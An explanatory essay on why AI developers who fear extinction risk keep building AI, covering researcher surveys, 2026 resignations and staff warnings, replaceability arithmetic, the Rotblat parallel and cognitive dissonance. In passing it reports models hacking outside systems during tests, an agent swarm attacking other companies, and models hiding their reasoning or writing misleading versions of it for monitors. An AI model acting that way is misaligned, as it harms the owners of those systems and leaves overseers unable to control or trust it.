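# Emotional responses to AI risk: why people who fear advanced AI keep building it, and what psychology says about them

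## What AI developers say they fear, and the puzzle it poses

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans or permanently ends their control over their future. Some people respond to the idea with dread, some dismiss it, and some joke about it. The responses of AI developers are especially hard to understand, because many of them say the technology could kill everyone, and most of those who say so keep working on it.

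The AI developers who fear advanced AI work mainly at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. They worry mainly about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Poor alignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but in a system far more capable than any human, which researchers call a superintelligence, it could mean that nobody can correct or stop it. Many researchers expect such systems to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

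Insiders also use "p(doom)", a person's estimated probability that AI ends in catastrophe, as shorthand for how worried that person is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the name as wry. The number is less exact than it looks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or some wider catastrophe. Collected estimates range from under 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), and sources can differ even on one person's estimate. For Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about AI risks, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50 percent and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10 to 20 percent.

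### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a post on X. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, and he thought it could happen by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sober words for the press but admit their fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

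Coxon had worked at both of the companies he criticised and described their staff differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, we need to explain both why some developers have not taken in what they are doing and why others who have taken it in continue.

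This is one man's impression, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. It also fits some people badly, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written two days earlier that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that it would because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners sooner or later.

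Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. This one stood out because it drew more than 100 million views within days. It also differed in a way that matters more here, because two people who still work at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that the most senior employees worry most. Nolan reports that Marks also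 said the companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks thinks researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

Others soon gave similar warnings. Paul Christiano, a long-established alignment researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", in one of the video testimonies that the nonprofit Palisade Research gathered from current and former lab staff. Reuters described the testimonies in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety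 risk*. In July, more than a thousand frontier-lab employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to slow the race.

A figure like Hubinger's, a 10 percent chance of losing some eight billion people, means 800 million deaths on average. Spread evenly over ten years, the risk is a little over 1 percent a year. Few people would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing, and even fewer would take a job building one.

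Yet development continued. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had hacked into outside systems during tests. But on the Tuesday that Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that by November many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the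 companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

The companies did not deny the problem. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The report's sources are anonymous and it says "many" without giving a figure, so we can't tell from it what share of the staff has these doubts. It does show that the fear now affects day-to-day decisions, whereas in September it appeared mostly in public statements.

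### How common the fear is among researchers

People who speak to reporters or post on X are not a random sample. The best-known attempt to get one comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which first surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the group's 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or, for the 2023 survey, in one of the field's main journals.

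In 2023 each respondent received one of three versions of a question about extinction. The broadest version asked for the probability of AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer among the 1,321 people who saw this version was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2 percent, which is higher because some respondents gave very high numbers. The median was 10 percent for the version about humans failing to control advanced AI and 5 percent for the one limited to the next hundred years. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance.

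Hubinger's figure is therefore less unusual among researchers than it sounds to outsiders. But it covers only ten years, while AI Impacts asked about a century or set no time limit.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods responds to the concern that worried people are more likely to fill in a survey about AI risk. The group invited around 20,000 researchers, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 15 percent took part. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer was also 5 percent.

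That last result is good evidence against a biased sample. But if people who have hardly considered the matter give the same answer as everyone else, "5 percent" may be partly a polite way of saying "unlikely, but who knows". A researcher can give that number without feeling much, which is very different from what Coxon describes.

Other survey results also support a calmer reading. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of something as bad as extinction. On a related question about the long-run effects of such AI, the mean probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference. More than half of those asked thought other people's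 concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

Researchers at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not the main concern, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two findings are compatible because people answering an open question mention what is already on their minds, which may not include a risk they would acknowledge if asked how probable it was. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still spend the working week worrying about misinformation.

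These findings are somewhat dated. AI Impacts ran another edition of its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, and models have improved enormously since respondents answered in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35 percent had told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them more optimistic. Because the figures come from different surveys, they are weak evidence of a trend, but the direction matches what lab staff have been saying.

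### Whether the fear is sincere

The puzzle exists only if the developers mean what they say. Critics argue that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, because it makes the product sound powerful, which raises valuations, and invites regulation that only the biggest companies can afford. The suspicion is natural, given the outsider's question in Axios' *The AI twilight zone*: if the technology is so dangerous, why race to build it?

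Coxon is a poor fit for this theory. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), although he still owns shares in OpenAI. Hubinger's reply also makes little sense as advertising, because it told customers and investors that the company has no plan for the central safety problem. Anthropic also planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it sold shares to the public, but this is weaker evidence against the theory, because companies routinely list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

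The surveys are harder for the critics to explain away. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5 percent chance, and many of the people AI Impacts contacts have no product to sell. So hype may explain how loudly some executives speak, but it cannot explain the belief itself. The belief could still be wrong, even if people hold it sincerely.

### Four reactions and six explanations

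Dread is the easiest reaction to recognise. *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026) reports that Coxon, in a BBC interview, described colleagues who were quietly making fallback plans, some of them thinking of buying property in the countryside. Years of fear can also wear people out.

Denial is much harder to identify. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called claims that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". He may have studied the argument and found it weak, or he may prefer not to look at it, and he would say the same thing either way. Laughter is common in the field's own vocabulary, including the term "p(doom)". Coxon told Axios that the word "doom" is "kind of silly" just before repeating that serious people expect possible extinction. The remaining reaction is to state the fear and keep working on AI.

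There are at least six explanations for this combination:

- Staying is a reasoned choice, because someone who expects others to build the technology anyway may think the world is safer with careful people among the builders.
- People justify themselves after the fact, easing the clash between what they believe and what they do (cognitive dissonance) or switching off self-blame for their part in harm (moral disengagement).
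- The thought of extinction is unbearable, so people lower their fear by not thinking about it and leave the danger as it was, which psychologists call defensive avoidance.
- People believe in the danger but do not believe that any action of theirs would reduce it.
- Each worried employee sees calm colleagues and wrongly concludes that the others are not worried, a situation known as pluralistic ignorance.
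- The dread is the mistake, and those who keep working are responding sensibly to a risk much smaller than the fear suggests.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, for different people or even for the same person. Coxon's account draws on more than one. It includes the belief that only Anthropic can be trusted to build advanced AI first, an argument a reasonable person could accept. But he also told Axios that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead, which sounds more like self-justification.

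### Reading the psychological evidence

Most of these explanations borrow a theory from psychology, where researchers have repeated some famous experiments without getting the original results. Readers need two technical ideas to judge these theories.

Effect size *d* measures how far apart two groups are. It is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals vary:

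*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose researchers give one group a frightening article about AI and another group a dull one, then measure everyone's anxiety on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. If the first group averages 54 and the second 50, *d* is the 4-point difference divided by 20, or 0.2, which psychologists call small. A random reader of the frightening article will then be more anxious than a random reader of the dull one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the articles had the same effect. For a *d* of 0.8, which counts as large, the figure is about 71 percent.

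To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, such as a *d* of 0.2, researchers need nearly 400 people in each group. Many classic studies used a few dozen. Studies that small can miss real effects, and they can also exaggerate the effects they find. With 40 people per group, a difference passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the measured *d* is at least about 0.45. If journals mostly print significant results, a true effect of 0.2 will appear in print at more than twice its real size, and some published effects will not exist at all.

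Multi-lab replication is the main remedy. Many laboratories repeat one experiment under a plan fixed in advance, so that nobody can choose the most flattering analysis afterwards, and they report the result whatever it is. Pooling the data gives a far more precise estimate of *d*, and comparing the laboratories shows whether the effect varies between them. A result near zero counts against the experiment but does not always refute the theory, because the procedure may have failed to produce the state of mind that the theory is about. Making a student volunteer feel slightly inconsistent for ten minutes is a limited substitute for spending years on a technology that one thinks might kill everyone.

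## The case that staying is a reasoned choice

Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still conclude, without deceiving themselves, that the world is safer if they help to build it. If advanced AI is coming whether or not any one engineer or company takes part, a worried person who refuses to work on it will not stop it and gives up a say in how it turns out.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the fullest statement of this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalls asking himself, before he co-founded the company, whether to work in the field at all. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the common picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability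 of disaster. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, had already called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts Amodei's own p(doom) at 10 to 25 percent. If developers can change that probability, people who fear disaster have a reason to work on AI themselves.

### Why a careful company would want to lead

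Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company builds AI carefully and still makes money, and its competitors copy its safety practices because they want the same staff and customers. For example, many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, although Coxon said his colleagues believed something close to that.

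The recruitment story doesn't include a specific practice or competitor, so outsiders can't check it. Better evidence came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators the kind of access to Anthropic that employees have. They would get desks, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the same step that day. In a race to the top, competitors should copy each other's safety measures in this way. But OpenAI was already under heavy pressure because its models had hacked another company in July, and it might have let evaluators in even without Anthropic's promise.

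A company at the front can influence its competitors more than one at the back, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and he thinks its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes.

He also argues that if careful developers like his company don't build advanced AI, either humanity loses the benefits or authoritarian states build it first. He thinks those benefits could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

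AI's large benefits are a good reason to build it eventually, but a weak reason to build it fast. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent 40 million of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lose 40 million lives, or half a percent of the eight billion people alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. People who put that chance at 10 percent or more should accept a good deal of delay, provided that developers use the time well. By September both Amodei and Altman were saying something similar.

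### What Amodei and Altman said in September 2026

Altman spoke to Fortune on 11 September, three days after Coxon resigned. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he called a 10 percent risk of catastrophe unacceptable. He did not think OpenAI could push capabilities much further without more progress on alignment and on understanding what its models are doing. He also said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he proposed that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument from evidence that people can monitor and control it.

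In his September essay, published the next day, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that, since the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

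He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are worth studying, and he now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed itself to only one of the three steps in his plan, the embedded evaluators. The others are common limits among companies in democratic countries and then an agreement with authoritarian governments. ABC News reports that he also wanted the US government to consider waivers from competition law, since rival companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking it. Umoh notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the proposed limits depend on coordination across the industry. Altman told his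 staff that week that OpenAI might slow down together with other labs, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree. On 13 September he publicly backed "pacing" and accepted that it would have drawbacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

After these statements, neither man can easily defend his company's speed as good in itself. Their remaining defence is that one company slowing down alone would achieve little. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not take away the companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. That makes the offer look easy to make, because nobody has to give up their place in the race. But his strategy depends on a careful company keeping its place, so he could hardly have offered anything else without abandoning that strategy.

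By early October the industry was signing a voluntary safety pact backed by President Trump. In *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Altman still considered catastrophic risks unacceptable but thought people would have to live with lesser harms from AI. In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

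He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because if rivals would continue anyway, things should get worse when the most careful company leaves, however dangerous the technology is. To keep the promise, he must think that at some point taking part becomes wrong whatever others do.

Many employees face the same conflict. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by ABC News that his friends in safety research feel that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

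### The arithmetic of staying

Part of Benton's dilemma is quantitative. An employee's work can add some amount of risk, *a*, for instance by making dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. It can also remove some amount, *b*, for instance by exposing a flaw in a model before release. If the employee leaves, the company hires someone equally skilled, who does the harmful part of the work with probability *r* and the protective part with probability *s*.

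If the employee stays, the work changes the risk by *a* − *b*. If the employee leaves, the replacement changes it by *ra* − *sb* on average. The difference that staying makes is:

(*a* − *b*) − (*ra* − *sb*) = (1 − *r*)*a* − (1 − *s*)*b*

Staying lowers the risk only if this number is negative, which means:

(1 − *s*)*b* > (1 − *r*)*a*

The left side is the protection the world would lose if the employee quit, and the right side is the harm that quitting would prevent.

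Suppose an engineer's work adds three chances in a million of catastrophe and removes two. Judged alone, the engineer makes the world more dangerous. Now suppose a replacement would have a 90 percent chance of doing the harmful part but only a 20 percent chance of taking the same precautions. Leaving would prevent 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 chances in a million of catastrophe, but lose precautions that prevent 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The engineer should stay, because staying leaves the risk 1.3 chances in a million lower than leaving would. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, each chance in a million means 8,000 expected deaths, so staying prevents about 10,000.

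The result depends heavily on the numbers, as a few invented cases show:

| Employee | *a* | *b* | *r* | *s* | Protection lost by leaving | Harm prevented by leaving | Effect of staying on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful engineer, easy to replace | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 lower |
| Careful engineer, hard to replace | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 higher |
| Safety researcher whose job many others could do | 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 lower |
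| Safety researcher with a rare commercial skill | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 higher |

People usually bring up replaceability to excuse harm, arguing that someone else would have done it anyway. But replaceability discounts the good a person does in the same way. Suppose a safety researcher whose job many others could do removes four units of risk and adds one, for an apparent benefit of three units. A replacement would probably have done about 90% of the same work, so the researcher's real benefit is about 0.3 units.

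If *r* and *s* are equal, they cancel out, and staying lowers the risk only if *b* is greater than *a*. So a harmful job doesn't become helpful just because someone else would do it. The person also has to believe that their replacement would be less careful.

That belief is plausible for an engineer who raises objections that colleagues would let pass, but less so for a member of a well-known safety team, because the applicants worry about the same things. The most gifted researchers are hard to replace, so their departure would slow the work down, and they can't excuse the harm by saying that someone else would do the same work. For the careful engineer in the table, staying stops being the safer choice once *r* falls below about 0.47.

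The same difficulty affects a leading company. Anthropic has more influence if it is ahead, but it is then also harder to replace, so less of the acceleration it causes would have happened without it. If competitors copy its safety practices, they become better replacements, which weakens the case for Anthropic's presence unless it keeps developing new practices.

The comparison also leaves out what the employee would do after leaving. If the careful engineer could remove 1.5 units of risk by testing models for an independent evaluator, but only 1.3 by staying, the engineer should leave. Amodei's reform makes this more likely, because evaluators with the same access as employees could do some of the protective work that only the builders could do before.

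Nobody can measure these quantities, and the people who estimate them usually already have the job. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows what a person must believe to stay for this reason.

### Exit and voice

Much of *b* is influence. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how people influence an organisation they think is going wrong. It distinguishes leaving the organisation (exit) from speaking up to change it (voice), and loyalty makes people more inclined to stay and try to change it. Umoh applied this scheme to the labs and said that staying brings access and influence, while leaving brings the freedom to speak publicly.

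Leaving and speaking out are separate decisions. Coxon and Benton did both, while Hubinger and Marks have spoken publicly and stayed. Other people leave without speaking out, or stay and keep quiet. The case for staying applies to this last group only if they argue in private.

Hirschman gives people who stay one strong argument. He found that exit can remove the people most likely to complain without improving the organisation, and Nigeria's railways were one of his examples. He wrote that voice was "fatally weakened" when the most valuable members or the most demanding customers left. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he wrote that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may even want to give their critics somewhere else to go. If everyone who fears AI left the frontier labs, only people who don't fear it would be left to train the next models.

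But voice is strongest when the company would hate to lose the speaker. An employee whom the company could replace within a week has little influence over it by threatening to leave. So a high *r*, which makes the harm a person does more excusable, also suggests a low *b*.

Hirschman also explained why voice may come late. Writing about immigrants to the United States, he argued that people who have given up a lot to join something feel strongly compelled to like it, so they put off admitting their doubts. He also noted that American officials are reluctant to resign over policies they oppose. Lab employees are in a different position from both groups, but many of them worked for years to get where they are, so they may also be slow to admit doubts.

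The events of 2026 provide some evidence that employees can influence a company by speaking up from inside. Amodei's September essay used the title of the employees' July request, *Pacing the Frontier*, and linked to it. But the essay also came four days after Coxon's resignation and after the summer's hacking incidents, so these may have influenced him as well.

### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

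The physicist Joseph Rotblat began working on the atomic bomb for a reason much like Anthropic's, though that reason later disappeared. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says that the idea of the bomb occurred to him in Poland in February 1939. He tried to put it out of his mind because he didn't think scientists should make such weapons, but he worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples. When Germany overran Poland that September, he decided that the only protection against a German bomb was for the Allies to have one too, so that they could threaten to retaliate.

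He told the interviewer that this argument allowed him to "still my conscience". *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a passage in which he wrote that he had gradually "worked out a rationale".

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944. He saw how much effort the bomb required even in the United States and realised that Germany was unlikely to build one. He kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late that year he learned that they had given up long before, and he asked to leave. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would fail.

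Rotblat described his colleagues' reasons for staying in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints as *Rotblat Account*. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. He wrote that all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

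This testimony comes from the one man who left, and he published it four decades later. The project's security officers also forbade him to discuss the matter once he had announced his decision, so he relied on conversations from before then and long after. He doesn't flatter himself, though, since he admits he could not guarantee that he would behave any better in a similar situation.

Of the reasons Rotblat recorded, only the argument about Japan resembles the case for staying at an AI lab. Curiosity and fear for one's career explain why people stay, but they don't show that staying makes anyone safer. The argument about Japan was also new. Rotblat recalled that the project's purpose gradually changed from deterring the bomb's use to using it as the work went on. A person who stays for a reason should be able to say what would make them leave. Rotblat could, but he still stayed for months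 after he began to have doubts.

His departure did not delay the bomb. He also left without voicing his objections, because the intelligence chief insisted that he hide his motive, and he agreed to tell people he was worried about his wife in Poland. In June 1945 a group of scientists objected from inside the project by submitting the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use nuclear weapons against civilians, and the physicist Leo Szilard followed it with a petition. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* records that both went unheeded. Rotblat's influence came later and from outside the project, through the Pugwash conferences of scientists against nuclear war, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

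AI companies at least know that their competitors exist. In the same week of September 2026, Fortune described OpenAI as leading the race, while Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic was winning. That disagreement suggests the race is close, so either company could expect the other to carry on without it. It's harder for them to know how fast a rival would go if nobody were chasing it, and Rotblat's experience shows that they could overestimate its speed.

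### When every competitor reasons this way

The main objection to the case for staying is that every company can make the same case, and each company that joins the race gives the others a reason to be in it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, raised this objection in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres argues that the people most afraid of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) did more than anyone to start the race to build it. In Torres's account, these people assumed that somebody would build it eventually and that it might as well be them.

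Torres compares people who fear AI but fund or build it to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. Torres can point to several examples. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who considers AI the biggest risk of the century, was an early investor in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Amodei and six others left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a competitor. Elon Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause and announced his own AI company four months later.

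Each company can be right that staying lowers the risk, even if the companies together raise it. Suppose five companies each have the careful engineer's numbers, this time in percentage points. Each adds 3 points of risk and removes 2, and each believes that if it withdrew, the others would do the harmful part of its work with a probability, *r*, of 90 percent. Withdrawing alone would then prevent only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points of harm and lose 1.6 points of protection, so each correctly concludes that staying lowers the risk by 1.3 points. But if all five withdrew at once, the most likely replacements would be gone too, and *r* might fall to 0.3. Each withdrawal would then prevent 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points of harm and still lose only 1.6 points of protection. By staying, the five together therefore raise the risk by 2.5 points, although none of them could lower it by leaving alone.

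Defenders of the labs can accept all of this. They conclude that companies need to slow down together, as Amodei and Altman proposed in September. Even if worried founders started the race, an employee deciding whether to resign today has to deal with it as it now is. Torres's claim that there would probably be no race without those founders is also hard to test, since DeepMind might have found other investors a little later.

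This reply works better for an employee than for a chief executive. An engineer can treat the race as given, but a leading company's plans and product launches help determine how fast its rivals think they must go. Amodei has admitted that being ahead accelerates the field. He had already doubted in January that good examples would be enough. Lockwood, in his notes on *The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes him as writing that commercial competition would make it ever harder to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own, and that "the only solution is legislation".

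Karpf agrees that competition is driving companies towards the worst outcomes, so he doesn't want them to set the pace. He thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint. Those commercial interests mean that governments should not rely on Amodei's judgement of how much speed the mission requires, even if his concern is genuine, as Karpf is willing to suppose.

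So the case for staying can be sound, but only for a careful employee who has real influence, would probably be replaced by someone less careful, and could do less good elsewhere. Not everyone who makes this case meets those conditions, and an employee who stays for the salary or the interest of the work could give the same explanation. Hinton has called his own version of it "the normal excuse".

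## Self-justification: cognitive dissonance and moral disengagement

In May 2023, Hinton told The New York Times why he had left Google. He said that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself "with the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He may well have been right, since many other people were working on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. But people seldom call a reason an excuse if it fully convinces them, and his need for consolation suggests that he was dealing with a feeling as well as an argument.

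Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance and Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement both describe how people come to rely on reasons like this one. Either could explain why someone keeps building a technology they fear, and neither assumes the person is lying.

### Four ways to relieve dissonance

Festinger, an American social psychologist, set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in a 1957 book. He argued that people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs conflict, or when they act against a belief, and that this discomfort drives them to remove the conflict, much as hunger drives them to eat. His student Aronson gives the example of smokers in an article he co-wrote for The Atlantic. Smokers who know that smoking can kill them can quit, or they can tell themselves that it keeps them thin and that being overweight is unhealthy too.

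The discomfort grows with the importance of the conflicting thoughts, and it shrinks as the person finds more thoughts that support the behaviour. Psychologists often write this as a ratio:

dissonance = *D* / (*D* + *C*)

*D* is the total importance of the thoughts that conflict with what the person is doing, and *C* is the total importance of the thoughts that support it. Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab believes that the work may be catastrophic, and this thought has an importance of 8. The salary and the interest of the work are reasons to stay, with a combined importance of 4. The dissonance is then 8/12, or 0.67. These numbers are invented, but they show what the researcher could do about it:

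- Change the belief. If the researcher decides that the danger isn't real, *D* falls to zero and so does the dissonance.
- Change the conduct. If the researcher resigns, the danger becomes a reason for the decision, while the lost salary and interesting work become reasons against it. The dissonance falls to 4/12, or 0.33.
- Add a justification. If the researcher decides that the world is safer with careful people among the builders, and this thought also has an importance of 8, the dissonance falls to 8/20, or 0.4.
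- Play down the matter. If the researcher still accepts the danger but treats it as remote, its importance might drop from 8 to 2, and the dissonance to 2/6, or 0.33.

Employees who say that AI could kill everyone have not changed that belief. If dissonance explains why they stay, they must be justifying their work or treating the danger as less pressing than they say it is. Justifying the work leaves some of the discomfort, which fits Benton's friends in safety research, who feel they may do harm whether they stay or leave.

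Resigning doesn't remove all the discomfort either. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, and someone who has given up that much has a motive to keep believing that the danger is real. Dissonance can therefore increase fear in people who quit as well as reduce it in people who stay, so it is unfair to use the theory only against those who stay.

### Bengio's account of his own change of mind

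Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, describes this conflict in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Bengio understood the argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for him and his career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe.

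He had reasons for feeling good about it. Human-level AI seemed decades or even centuries away, and he expected society to benefit greatly long before then. It also seemed too early to design safety measures, since future systems would probably work quite differently from current ones. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he was content to continue his own research, which aimed to make AI capable of deliberate reasoning.

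In Festinger's terms, Bengio played the danger down by placing it in the distant future, and he justified his work by its benefits. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. But within a month or two it had impressed him, and he began to rethink how far away human-level AI was. He came to expect it within 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He eventually changed his conduct, signing the 2023 letter calling for a pause and telling Time that he would shift his research towards safety.

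He found the process painful. He told Time that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone." In his essay he writes that most people want to see themselves as good, so they brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. Some days he wished he could do the same.

An ordinary change of mind would look much like this, though. Many of his colleagues also thought human-level AI was far off, and the systems in his own laboratory were very weak compared with people. When better evidence arrived, he changed his view within months, which is faster than one would expect from someone protecting a comfortable belief. But he had known Russell's argument for several years without applying it to himself, which does suggest self-protection. The apparent distance of the danger explains why he felt no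 urgency, but it doesn't fully explain why it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous.

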